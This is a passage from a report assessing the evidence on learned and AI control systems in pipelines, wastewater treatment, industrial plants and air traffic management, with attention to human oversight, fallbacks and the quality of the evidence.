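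Other methods detect a leak by its effect on pressure. When a pipe breaks suddenly, a drop in pressure travels both ways along the line at roughly a kilometre a second. If sensors at the two ends of a 100-kilometre line register it after 30 and 70 seconds, the break is 30 kilometres from the first sensor. However, a pump that stops can send out a similar wave, and a slowly growing leak may produce no sharp wave.

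A real-time hydraulic model uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate what every sensor should read, then compares this with the actual readings. It handles changing flow better because it continuously recalculates line pack. Engineers may tune its friction values to the line, but they also write the equations, so all of these methods are conventional. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* (2011) recommends no single method. It matches balances to small leaks, and computational monitoring and rate-of-change alarms to large ones, which need a faster response.

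### Who notices a leak first

The official US figures on leak detection are old and come from *Leak Detection Study* (2012), which PHMSA commissioned from Kiefner and Associates. According to SEJ's news summary, *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, control rooms identified 17% of leaks on hazardous-liquid lines, 16% on gas transmission lines and under 1% on the gas distribution pipes that serve homes and businesses. Members of the public were more likely to identify a spill than the companies' detection systems were.

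In comments on the study, the American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines objected that it had not examined whether leak detection would have reduced the harm in each incident (API/AOPL, 2012). This is a fair point about the benefits of better software, but it doesn't change the findings on who noticed the leaks. The 17% figure is also not the detection rate of leak software, since many of the leaks may have been too small for any balance calculation to detect.

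PHMSA tightened US rules in 2019, citing the 2010 spill near Marshall, Michigan, which released at least 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Section 195.444 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires nearly all hazardous-liquid pipelines to have an "effective" leak detection system, and operators must consider factors such as the line's length, the product it carries and the speed of detection. The rule doesn't specify the smallest leak a system must detect or how many false alarms it may raise, so a company can comply without publishing either figure.

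### Field tests of learned detectors

The most informative public test used data from three unnamed pipeline operators. Southwest Research Institute carried it out under a PHMSA contract, and Vickers and Spidle (2022) describe it in *Improving the Reliability, Detection and Accuracy Capabilities of Existing Leak Detection Systems*. The operators had simulated leaks by withdrawing measured amounts of liquid, mostly between 0.5% and 4.5% of the flow. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce pipeline readings and treated a large reproduction error as a sign of a leak.

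Vickers and Spidle give two sets of counts for operators A and B without explaining the difference. The table converts both sets into rates. "Detected" is the share of readings during withdrawals that the system flagged, and "false" is the share of normal readings that it flagged.

| Data | Conventional: detected | Conventional: false | Learned: detected | Learned: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first count | 67% | 16% | 61% | 19% |
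| A, second count | 59% | 5% | 52% | 17% |
| B, first count | 5% | 23% | 42% | 0% |
| B, second count | 100% | 30% | 45% | 21% |
| C | No data | No data | 52% | 24% |

For operator A, the learned detector was worse than the existing system on both measures in both counts. For operator B, it was either far more sensitive than the existing system or less than half as sensitive, depending on the count. Vickers and Spidle conclude that the learned method was at least as sensitive as the existing systems in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the results for A.

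The tests were also short or included few withdrawals, which limits what they can show. Operator A supplied three days of data with 16 withdrawals, operator C ten days with six, and operator B a full year with only two. A detector that caught all 24 withdrawals could still have a true miss rate above 10%. Operator B's data contain about one reading a minute, so with a false alarm rate of 21% in daily use, about five hours of readings would be wrongly flagged as leaks every day, although a run of flagged readings would probably count as one alarm.

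Leak detectors can score much better in the laboratory because the test is easy. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a detector from their own research programme that had scored close to 100%. The detector used pressure readings from a six-metre loop carrying air and water to distinguish between no leak, one hole and two holes. The earlier test included every combination of air and water flow in both the training and the test data. When they repeated the test this way, accuracy was 93.3%. When they tested the detector only on flow conditions absent from its training, accuracy fell to 59.1%, and 34.1% of the no-leak samples triggered a false alarm.

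Error rates measured on a short test loop with air in the water are a poor guide to those on a long oil pipeline. A pipeline's flow rate and product also change, so a model trained last month may meet a combination that was not in its training data. Suleiman and colleagues found a similar fall in accuracy on a separate set of acoustic recordings from a gas pipeline. Southwest Research Institute had comparable trouble with a neural network that uses cameras to look for small leaks. A researcher there said in ASME's *Machine Learning Applies to Pipeline Leaks* that a system trained in some conditions "gets tripped up in others", especially by shade.

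Fibre-optic sensing could find leaks too small to detect by comparing the flow into and out of a pipeline. A cable beside the pipe carries pulses of light, and the light scattered back reveals vibration or a change in temperature at each point along the cable. Operators can then use a machine-learning model to try to distinguish a leak from a passing lorry or a digger. Enbridge's *Alternative Leak Detection Technologies Report* (2017) describes the Canadian company's pilots of newer sensors on its own lines, as well as a joint industry facility for testing sensors in soil. Trials like these could supply the missing error rates if operators published the number of false alarms per kilometre per year along with the leaks detected.

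Vendors' figures are usually less informative. Pipewise's *Reducing False Alarms on a Produced Water Pipeline* advertises a cut in false alarms of over 95% at an unnamed "large Canadian midstream operator". This is grade 1 evidence. Better meters or a longer balancing period could cut false alarms that much without machine learning.

### After the alarm

A leak alarm normally goes to a person. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates pipelines in the state, says detection systems alert the operator "so that appropriate actions can be taken". PHMSA's fact sheet describes trained controllers using the system to estimate where the leak is so they can isolate that part of the line. API's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines*, the industry's standard guidance, also treats the software as an aid to controllers and covers their training and retraining.

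The National Transportation Safety Board found that in the Marshall accident, Enbridge's control room staff misread the alarms and twice restarted the broken line. The leak continued for more than 17 hours. Frequent false alarms make this kind of mistake more likely. Emerson's *Accurate Alarms for Upstream Pipeline Leak Detection*, a supplier's case study, describes an oil and gas producer in Calgary whose field staff began ignoring alarms when about 40 arrived each month.

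Automatic shutdown would remove the hesitation, but it can also be dangerous. In the example pipeline, the oil moves at about 1.4 metres a second. A valve that stopped it instantly would raise the pressure just upstream by about 12 bar, which could damage a line already running near its pressure limit. Valves therefore close gradually, and pumps have to stop in the right order.

Some safety devices act without human approval. Local devices stop a pump when its pressure crosses a fixed limit, and some valves, mostly on gas lines, close when the pressure falls faster than a set rate. Both use conventional thresholds, and there appears to be no public account of a pipeline where a learned model triggers a shutdown by itself.

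A learned alarm filter described as advisory could have more influence than that term implies if it hides the alarms it classifies as false, because nobody can then overrule it. If it only ranks alarms, the controller can still check those at the bottom. Suppose a line has 480 alarms a year and the filter hides 95% of them. The controller can investigate the remaining 24 properly, which may well prevent another spill like the one at Marshall, but a real leak among the 456 hidden alarms would go unseen until a different system or a passer-by detected it.

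### Choosing pumps and compressors

Learned models are better established in saving energy, where a mistake usually costs money and seldom causes a spill. The power needed to overcome friction rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so running the example line at 1,200 cubic metres an hour for half the day and 800 for the other half takes about 12% more energy than moving the same amount of oil at a steady 1,000. Conventional software can calculate this, but a learned model might improve the result by predicting how much power each worn pump will actually draw.

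Enbridge gives its controllers a tool of this type, the Energy Optimiser. World Pipelines' *Enbridge collaborates with Microsoft to use AI for enhanced safety emissions reduction* reports that it gives controllers real-time information for deciding how to move liquids efficiently. An Enbridge executive confirms in Calgary Economic Development's *Latest technologies help propel Enbridge* that the tool uses machine learning. This is grade 2 evidence of an advisory model, and neither account includes a measured saving.

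CruxOCM's software goes further and operates the equipment. CruxOCM says that its pipeBOT product, which the US refiner Phillips 66 uses, can cut controllers' manual commands by up to 85%. In October 2026 CruxOCM (2026) advertised a conference talk on production results from "closed-loop pipeline automation", with a customer identified in the title only as "Client". But Knott describes the method as combining on/off actions, such as starting a pump, with continuous adjustment of pressure, which is classical automatic control. The AI that Knott mentions is mainly a system for answering questions in plain English, which was still in beta. CruxOCM's closed loop is not evidence of learned control unless the company shows that a model fitted to data chooses the commands.

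The company has also received public money to field-test two products, one of which may later be better documented. Emissions Reduction Alberta's *Demonstration of Dynamic Power Optimization Software to Reduce Energy Consumption* lists the project as active, with $1.5 million in funding towards its $3.72 million cost, but gives no results.

Gas pipelines use compressors instead of pumps. The best-documented program for optimising them belongs to TC Energy, which has more than 1,000 compressors in North America. *Compression Optimization Tool (COT)* (Stinson, Kluge and Bell, 2025) describes how the program looks for the combination of compressors that meets a station's current flow and pressure with the least fuel. It runs every 15 minutes for every US station and flags a better combination only after four runs in a row have found one. A small team then checks the data, planned maintenance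 and the station's known limits before contacting the supervisors in gas control. Those supervisors validate a recommendation before anyone carries it out, according to *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, an account by AVEVA, TC Energy's software supplier.

Between June 2023 and January 2025, TC Energy acted on 180 recommendations, about nine a month, and credits them with avoiding 54,000 tonnes of greenhouse-gas emissions. Stinson and colleagues do not report how many recommendations staff rejected or how they calculated the saving. The tool is clearly advisory, but it is unclear how much of it relies on machine learning. TC Energy says it combines machine learning with engineering and combinatorics, but the steps it describes are explicit calculations that use performance curves for each type of compressor and check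 every feasible combination. A station with five compressors has only 31 ways to run at least one of them, so a conventional program can try them all.

Gas demand forecasts could affect the same decisions. Gas compresses much more than oil, so a company can store extra gas in the pipe by raising the pressure before a cold morning. TC Energy's tool lets staff test a combination of compressors against planned outages and expected flows and pressures, but they have to supply the expected values themselves.

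## Water supply and wastewater treatment

At more than 200 French wastewater plants, software built on learned models adjusts the air supply to the treatment tanks without staff approving each change, whereas TC Energy's staff check every compressor recommendation before anyone acts on it. The French plants provide some of the best public evidence on learned control in critical infrastructure because outside economists have measured the results. There is much less evidence for drinking water, sewers and chemical dosing.

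### Why plants blow air into the tanks

Bacteria do most of the cleaning in a wastewater plant. With oxygen, they consume organic waste and turn ammonium into nitrate. Other bacteria then turn the nitrate into nitrogen gas in the absence of oxygen, and the gas escapes into the atmosphere. Plants therefore need periods or zones with aeration and others without. Too little aeration leaves ammonium in the water and may breach the plant's discharge permit, while too much wastes electricity and interferes with nitrate removal. Aeration typically uses about half of a plant's electricity.

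A conventional controller measures dissolved oxygen and adjusts the blowers to hold it at a setpoint, such as 2 milligrams per litre. Oxygen dissolves more slowly as the water approaches saturation, at about 9 milligrams per litre. Lowering the setpoint from 2 to 1 milligram per litre widens the gap to saturation from 7 to 8, which reduces the air needed by about an eighth if the bacteria use the same amount of oxygen.

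Some plants add a second controller that raises the oxygen setpoint when ammonium is too high and lowers it when ammonium is low, but this controller reacts late. If water takes four hours to reach an ammonium sensor at the end of the tank, the sensor doesn't detect a surge that arrives at 07:00 until 11:00, when the tank already holds hours of undertreated water. Operators often guard against this by aerating more than necessary all day. A model that predicts the surge from the weather, the time of day and recent flows can raise the setpoint at 07:00 and lower it when the load is light, while the conventional controller still runs the blowers.

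### What economists measured in France

*Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that the French start-up Purecontrol supplies to Veolia, one of the world's largest water companies. Its models, which include neural networks and linear regression, estimate incoming flow, pollution and the effect of forecast rain. An optimisation program then searches for the cheapest aeration plan that meets the quality limits, and sends setpoints to the plant's existing automation. Veolia aims to equip about 500 plants, and the second wave of the roll-out had reached 204 by July 2025.

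The study covers 164 plants between January 2022 and July 2025. Plants switched to learned control at different times, so the researchers could compare the change at each plant with the change at those that had not yet switched. The baseline was automatic control with fixed thresholds, which engineers had set when the plant opened and rarely updated. Under full-time learned control, a plant used 5.4% less electricity over the first ten weeks and spent 8.2% less on it. Costs fell more than electricity use because the system cut aeration mainly when electricity was expensive. The percentages would be roughly twice as large for aeration alone.

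Ammonium in the water fell by 0.29 milligrams per litre from a baseline of 1.73, and nitrate fell by 0.51 from 1.97. The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by 79%, which would raise a plant's compliance from 95% of the time to about 97%. These results come from manual samples, which plants had to take only once every ten days, so short breaches between samples could have been missed.

After installation, the system was off 42% of the time. Abitbol and colleagues sorted about 447,000 hours of interruptions by cause. In 46% of them the plant had not authorised the system to take control, in 24% Purecontrol's own team had taken over, and in 30% the connection had failed. Each time, the plant went back to threshold control. Local managers therefore do use their veto, and plants regularly run on the fallback. Electricity use was 2.8% higher during the off periods than before installation,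 but most of the increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for periods when people had switched the system off on purpose. The increase may therefore not mean that staff had lost skill or attention.

Including the periods when it was off, installing the system cut electricity use by 3.0% and costs by 4.6%. For the average plant, that saves roughly €3,000 a year, barely more than the system's annual cost of about €2,800. Abitbol and colleagues reach a much more favourable result by using a saving of €199 a week under full-time control, but 8.2% of the average plant's bill is only about €100 a week.

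This is grade 4 evidence, although most of the data came from Purecontrol. The company's *From innovation to standard* (2026) advertises an 18% cut in the energy cost of aeration. That claim is reasonable for a plant where the system is always on, since doubling the study's 8.2% gives about 16%.

### Trials at single plants

A large plant in Modena, Italy, replaced its old controller with a model predictive one. *Real-time Model Predictive Control of a Wastewater Treatment Plant* (Bernardelli, Gelli and colleagues, 2019) describes small learned networks that forecast ammonium and nitrate more than 30 minutes ahead. A search procedure then picks the oxygen setpoint that best balances nitrogen against energy use, within a fixed range of airflow. When the forecast load is high, the procedure gives more weight to water quality.

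In March 2019 the plant alternated between the two controllers. The new controller used 10.7% less air and an estimated 10.4% less power. Total nitrogen fell by 5.1%, but ammonium rose by 2.8%. Bernardelli and colleagues say these figures come from an "extended run", but they also link them to a test period of 110 five-minute samples, or about nine hours. If the figures come from those nine hours, a temporary drop in load could account for much of the difference. The plant then adopted the new controller permanently, but it is unclear whether the controller has remained in use since 2019.

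*The X of Industrial Control, Data-Driven Modelling, and Digital Twins at WRRFs* (Sparks, 2025) reports a trial at the Nansemond plant in Virginia of a model that combines process equations with learned forecasts of the equations' error. The equations alone mispredicted ammonia by an average of 1.94 milligrams per litre, and the learned corrections reduced this to 0.37. The combined model then set the oxygen level in one tank while a neighbouring tank kept ordinary control, so both were exposed to the same weather and load. Ammonia was off target by an average of 0.81 milligrams per litre in the ordinary tank and 0.55 in the test tank. The test tank's error fell to 0.20 after tuning and the addition of conventional feedback, so more than half of the total improvement came with a step that involved no new learning. The tanks also differ physically, which may explain part of the difference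 between them.

Suppliers report larger savings but give less detail. At Élancourt, near Paris, software from the water company SUEZ adjusts the blowers every 15 minutes and switches to a "Safe Mode" if data or communications fail. SUEZ's *Aquadvanced® Plant Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* reports that the software cut aeration energy by 15% over six months, but does not describe the baseline.

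| Site | Comparison | Energy | Water quality | Time off or in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 French plants | Plants not yet switched | −5.4%, whole plant | Ammonium and nitrate lower | 42% |
| Modena | Old and new control in turn | −10.4%, estimated | Nitrogen lower, ammonium slightly higher | No figure |
| Nansemond | Neighbouring tank | No figure | Ammonia closer to target | No figure |
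| Élancourt | Not described | −15%, aeration only | No permit breaches | "Availability" of 97% |

The 97% at Élancourt and the 42% in France measure different things. Availability normally means that a system could run, even though a plant manager may keep it switched off. All the systems work within some constraints, but none of the four accounts gives a numerical range for the oxygen setpoint. The French system is best classed as a bounded closed loop, because the plant's own automation carries out the setpoints and takes over when the learned system stops.

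Other claims need more caution. At the Beaurade plant in Rennes, Purecontrol's software issued new setpoints every minute, and the city chose whether the software should prioritise lower costs or lower greenhouse-gas emissions. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, an account by the trial's organiser, reports electricity savings of about 20% but doesn't state the baseline. In a case study from the main plant in Trier, Germany, Xylem (2025), another supplier, claims to have saved over 20% of aeration energy, which it equates to 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or the consumption of 50 four-person households. Those figures cannot all be right, because they imply that each household uses only 80 kilowatt-hours a year and that the blowers at a city's main plant draw an average of about two kilowatts, roughly as much as a kettle.

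### Similar savings from conventional control

Better control can save as much energy without machine learning. *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III* (Lozano Avilés, Del Cerro Velázquez and Lloréns Pascual del Riquelme, 2020) reports a cut in energy use of more than 40% from a new aeration strategy and a redesign of the installation at a plant in Murcia, Spain. *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (Heo, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a 16.7% cut in electricity use in a full-scale nitrogen-removal process. The paper calls its controller AI, but the controller relies on a mathematical model of the process and an algorithm "inspired from" reinforcement learning.

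Model predictive control may or may not use AI, since the model that makes the predictions can consist of equations or of fitted weights. Modena's model was learned from data, while Neto, Mulas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities*, used process equations in a proof of concept. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of plants that filter treated water through membranes, warns that grouping the two approaches together overstates how mature learned control is.

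A learned controller should therefore have to beat a well-tuned modern controller, but most trials compare it with something older. In the French results, the fifth of plants that had used the least energy per unit of water before installation saw no significant saving, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

### Chemicals, pumps, sewers and leaks

Plants add iron salts and other chemicals to remove phosphorus and help solids settle. Too small a dose risks a permit breach, so operators tend to overdose. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) notes that dosing still depends heavily on operators' experience. The study trained a neural network on 227 roughly daily records from a plant in northern China, then used it as a simulated plant to train three reinforcement learning agents. The best agent scored 70.3 on a combined measure of water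 quality and cost, against 61.0 for the proportional control that plants use in practice. None of the agents controlled dosing at a real plant. They were scored on the same simulation they were trained on, so an agent could score well by exploiting the simulation's errors.

Claims that AI controls chemical dosing in working plants are harder to check. Ling, Zhang and colleagues report that a proprietary system autonomously adjusted the treatment of industrial wastewater at full scale. Purecontrol's *Optimizing wastewater treatment plants and networks with artificial intelligence* advertises a 50% cut in phosphorus-removal chemicals. The French study measured only aeration control, so it provides no evidence for that figure.

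Purecontrol also says that it adjusts sewer pumping stations to the weather to limit overflows. Pumping a storage tank down before a storm makes room for the rain. Doing so unnecessarily wastes a little electricity, but failing to do so before a storm can send sewage into a river. This task does not require a learned model either. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019), which applied reinforcement learning to this kind of pumping, describes an earlier controller whose hand-written rules made the pumps respond faster on wet days to prevent flooding and more slowly on dry days to keep the tank from emptying.

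For drinking water, the evidence is little more than a product list. Purecontrol's *Webinars* page lists pumping and storage optimisation and leak detection, but gives no results for either. Pump scheduling usually needs a learned model only for the demand forecast. A conventional optimisation program can then fill the tanks when electricity is cheap, and level switches can stop the pumps if the forecast is wrong.

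Leak detection in water mains almost has to be advisory, because a crew must locate the pipe and dig. If a district that normally draws 6 cubic metres an hour at 03:00 draws 10 one night, a model that accounts for the season and the day of the week can help operators judge whether the extra flow comes from a burst or from garden sprinklers. There appears to be no public account of a learned model that closes valves automatically, which could cut off homes and fire hydrants. Burst prediction is further from live operation, because it mainly helps planners choose which pipes to replace.

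Elsewhere in the sector, learned control is still mostly limited to simulation. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* finds that many reinforcement-learning controllers for membrane plants, including desalination plants, have been tested only against models. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) used 2.7 years of simulated operation to train a policy for the tanks that turn sludge into biogas. Other learned software is advisory by design. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a learned simulator that ranks eight possible oxygen and valve plans for an operator to consider.

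### A distillation column and a data centre

Two cases outside public infrastructure show what persuaded operators to stop approving each action. The first is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level in one distillation column steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

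The equipment supplier Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model set the valves itself for 840 hours. Operators did not take over during that time, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the model's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing, and in 2026 an ENEOS manager said it had been running for more than four years.

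The model operates within rule-based limits, and the plant's original alarms and automatic safety shutdowns stay active. Operators can switch it off and return to normal control. It is therefore a bounded closed loop, but it controls the plant more directly than the French system does, because it moves valves instead of changing a setpoint. The reported 40% saving in steam is relative to manual control, so it does not show that the model would beat a good conventional controller. The evidence is grade 2. The operator confirms the use, but Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article.

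The operators took time to trust the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. They were probably more willing to leave it running because they could stop it.

Operators at Google's data centres asked for cooling control to be automated. A system introduced in 2016 recommended ways to save energy on cooling, but carrying them out took too much effort, as Swissgrid's staff also found with their advisory tool. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced it. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions whose predicted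 effects are too uncertain and those that break the operators' safety rules, then sends the best remaining action to the data centre. The local control system checks it against a second set of limits before acting, and takes over if the AI breaches a limit or an operator switches the AI off.

Over nine months, the saving relative to the period before AI control grew from 12% to about 30%. Google restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. It is not publicly known whether the system still runs in this form. People often cite it as a success for reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it because it lacks a primary source to confirm the method. The survey does count later live trials at two other sites, for which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports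 savings of about 9% and 13%.

In both cases the process was slow enough for people to intervene, and the old controls could take over at any moment. Wastewater tanks share these advantages, because conditions in them change over minutes and hours. But while a sensor registers a rising temperature at once, operators who test for ammonium every ten days may not learn of a bad decision until long after the water has reached the river.

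### Small plants and shared suppliers

Few treatment plants are the right size for these products. Veolia's roll-out was meant for plants that serve the equivalent of 10,000 to 50,000 people, because smaller ones were not expected to repay the cost. In practice, 70 of the 164 plants in the study were below 10,000, but only two of those were below 2,000. About 80% of France's 21,474 plants are below 2,000, although together they provide only 9% of the country's treatment capacity. The study's figures imply that about one French plant in twenty has a capacity between 10,000 and 100,000. For plants above 100,000, Veolia prefers its own AI systems.

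SUEZ also sets its minimum at 10,000 residents, and its prices help explain why. For a plant the size of Élancourt's, with 40,000 residents, it quotes about €6,000 a year plus at least €1,000 for installation. The estimated saving is €7,500 a year, which leaves at most €500 in the first year. A plant a quarter of the size would save perhaps €1,900 a year, so the subscription would have to fall by more than two thirds to pay for itself. Custom projects cost far more. Chico, California, budgeted $300,000 for its predictive oxygen controller, according to Wastewater Digest's *Automatic Ammonia Control* (2021).

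Instruments are another obstacle. Purecontrol's system needs live flow measurements, a probe for oxygen or a related chemical reading, and regular tests for ammonium and nitrate, and staff must clean and calibrate the probes. Even large plants struggle with this, and *Addressing Controllability Challenges in Aeration Systems* (2025) proposes a new control method partly because ammonium probes are unreliable. There appears to be no published count of small plants with both the sensors and the staff to maintain them.

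Plants that cannot develop such software themselves depend on a few suppliers. Abitbol and colleagues report that one set of Purecontrol servers supports about 500 plants. If the servers fail, each plant can return to its local controls. A faulty update that sent plausible but low oxygen setpoints would be worse, because local controllers at many plants would hold oxygen too low at the same time, and ammonium could enter many rivers on the same day. This would be a greater danger than the effect on electricity demand, which would be small. At the study's average of 66 kilowatts per plant, all 500 plants draw about 33 megawatts, a third of the shift in the earlier example of 500 pumping stations.

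## Air traffic control

Human controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart, even when two airliners are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that no system in operation automates this decision, and that controllers' tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. Learned models are mostly used earlier, to forecast traffic so that planners can prevent congestion.

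### One flight from plan to landing

For a flight from Madrid to London Heathrow, the airline files a plan with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Software checks the route against published rules and sends accepted plans to the control centres along the way. Staff normally deal only with plans the software rejects. None of this needs machine learning, and the UK flight-planning system that failed in August 2023 was also conventional software. If Eurocontrol expects more flights in a sector (a block of airspace) than the controllers there can handle, another program gives some flights later take-off times, broadly in the order they were due to reach the sector.

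Once the flight is airborne, tracking software estimates its position. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the tracker that serves London's control centre, which combines data from several types of radar with signals from the aircraft and updates about every six seconds. Trackers typically blend a prediction with each new measurement. If the predicted distance from a beacon is 10.0 miles and radar measures 10.4, a tracker that gives the measurement a weight of one quarter places the aircraft at 10.1. The weight comes from equations and stated assumptions about radar error, not from training.

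Conflict-alert software projects each aircraft's track forward. Aircraft en route must stay at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft at the same height, 35 miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute, will break that limit in two minutes. Short-term alerts cover roughly that period. The software warns the controller, who has to choose an instruction and give it to the pilots.

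Near Heathrow, a program called an arrival manager proposes a landing order and calculates how long each flight must be delayed. Controllers then slow or turn the aircraft to create those delays. On the final approach, a spacing tool marks on the radar screen how closely one aircraft may follow another. Heathrow's tool, in use since 2015, sets this gap by time instead of distance. At a ground speed of 160 knots, a 4-mile gap lasts 90 seconds. If a headwind cuts the ground speed to 120 knots, the same gap lasts 120 seconds, so fewer aircraft can land. The tool would then reduce the gap to 3 miles to keep it at 90 seconds.

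| Stage | Method | Learned? | Must a controller act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-plan check | Rules | No | No; staff correct rejected plans |
| Take-off times | Traffic forecast, priority rules | Sometimes, in the forecast | Yes, the tower applies them |
| Radar tracking | Statistical equations | No | No |
| Conflict alert | Projected tracks, fixed limits | No | Yes |
| Landing order | Rules or optimisation | Sometimes, in predicted times | Yes |
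| Final spacing | Separation tables, wind, predicted speeds | Sometimes | Yes |

### Learned tools around the controller

Flight plans are a poor guide to where aircraft will fly, because controllers often give pilots short cuts. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, uses a neural network trained on past flights to predict the real routes. Supervisors use the resulting traffic forecast to decide how many sectors to open. A wrong prediction may leave a sector short of staff, but the network does not direct aircraft. This is grade 2 evidence because it comes from Eurocontrol itself.

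Tools that help controllers space arriving aircraft can use learned models to predict how fast each aircraft will fly its final approach, which runway exit it will take and how soon it will clear the runway. A tool that allows every aircraft 60 seconds on the runway wastes ten seconds whenever one leaves in 50. If a learned model predicts 50 seconds and the aircraft takes 65, the controller may have to tell the next crew to abandon its landing, which is safe but expensive. These tools can also work from fixed tables, so an airport may have one without using a learned model.

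Digital towers replace the view from the window with cameras, and can include image recognition. In 2019 NATS, the main UK provider of air traffic control, began a trial at Heathrow of software that learns to recognise when a landing aircraft has left the runway. When low cloud hides the runway from Heathrow's tower, controllers have to leave larger gaps between arrivals. The trial ran alongside normal operations without influencing them.

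Speech recognition can transcribe radio calls and check whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. Real errors are rare, so false warnings can outnumber them. If pilots repeat 200 instructions an hour and get one wrong, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones produces about four false warnings for each real error. Software could also use the transcript to automatically enter the height a controller has assigned to an aircraft. This would save typing, but a wrongly transcribed number would pass into any conflict-detection tool that relies on assigned heights.

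### What the FAA bought in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. In June 2026 it chose the company Air Space Intelligence to supply two systems. According to the US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace the decades-old software at the FAA's national command centre, which balances traffic against capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is an addition to FMDS that predicts congestion and proposes changes to schedules and routes, mainly before take-off.

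SMART began limited operation on 21 September, for flights at Washington's three main airports. On 10 November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 centres that handle en-route traffic in the US. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, FAA specialists in Washington review the software's output and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Managers there decide whether to act on them.

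SMART is therefore advisory, and people have at least two chances to stop a bad recommendation. The FAA says it cannot replace controllers or "take over control of an aircraft", according to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). SMART is narrower than the tool that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, described earlier in the year. In AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Duffy predicts that a controller will get a notice up to two hours before a conflict and can slightly change one aircraft's path. The deployed system sends its recommendations first to planners and managers, and they concern congestion more than conflicts between pairs of aircraft.

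The FAA reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying. The FAA has not explained what it compared these flights with, or how many recommendations managers rejected. Its announcements also do not specify which parts of SMART are fitted to data. The evidence is grade 2 for SMART's use and its place in the chain of decisions, but weak for its benefits.

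Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA on 9 October, calling for a pause until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after the launch. If the evaluation began at the launch, it would not end until 20 December. The announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

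Any evaluation should examine how independently staff can check SMART's recommendations, because SMART will use FMDS data and the command centre will also rely on FMDS to monitor traffic. If FMDS overstates a route's capacity, SMART may recommend that route to too many flights, and a manager who checks the recommendation in FMDS will see the same wrong figure. Controllers could still hold aircraft back, so the likely result is delays and extra work, possibly at several centres at once.

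The supplier's earlier record comes from airlines. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, who plan and monitor its flights, use the supplier's software. The airline's Bret Peyton calls the software "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Success at one airline is limited evidence for the national system, because an airline can choose the best route for its own flights, while the FAA has to reconcile the routes of all airlines.

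On 13 November, three days after the announcement, the FAA halted departures nationwide for several hours. It blamed ageing equipment and ruled out SMART as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had led to a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

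### Project Bluebird

Researchers in the UK are testing software for the decision that SMART leaves to controllers. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a detailed simulation, known as a digital twin, of the airspace that London's control centre manages. The simulation uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also receive live traffic data. In the simulation, an AI agent controls one or more sectors and issues instructions as a controller would, such as a new heading, height or speed. Aircraft in those sectors respond to its instructions, while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths.

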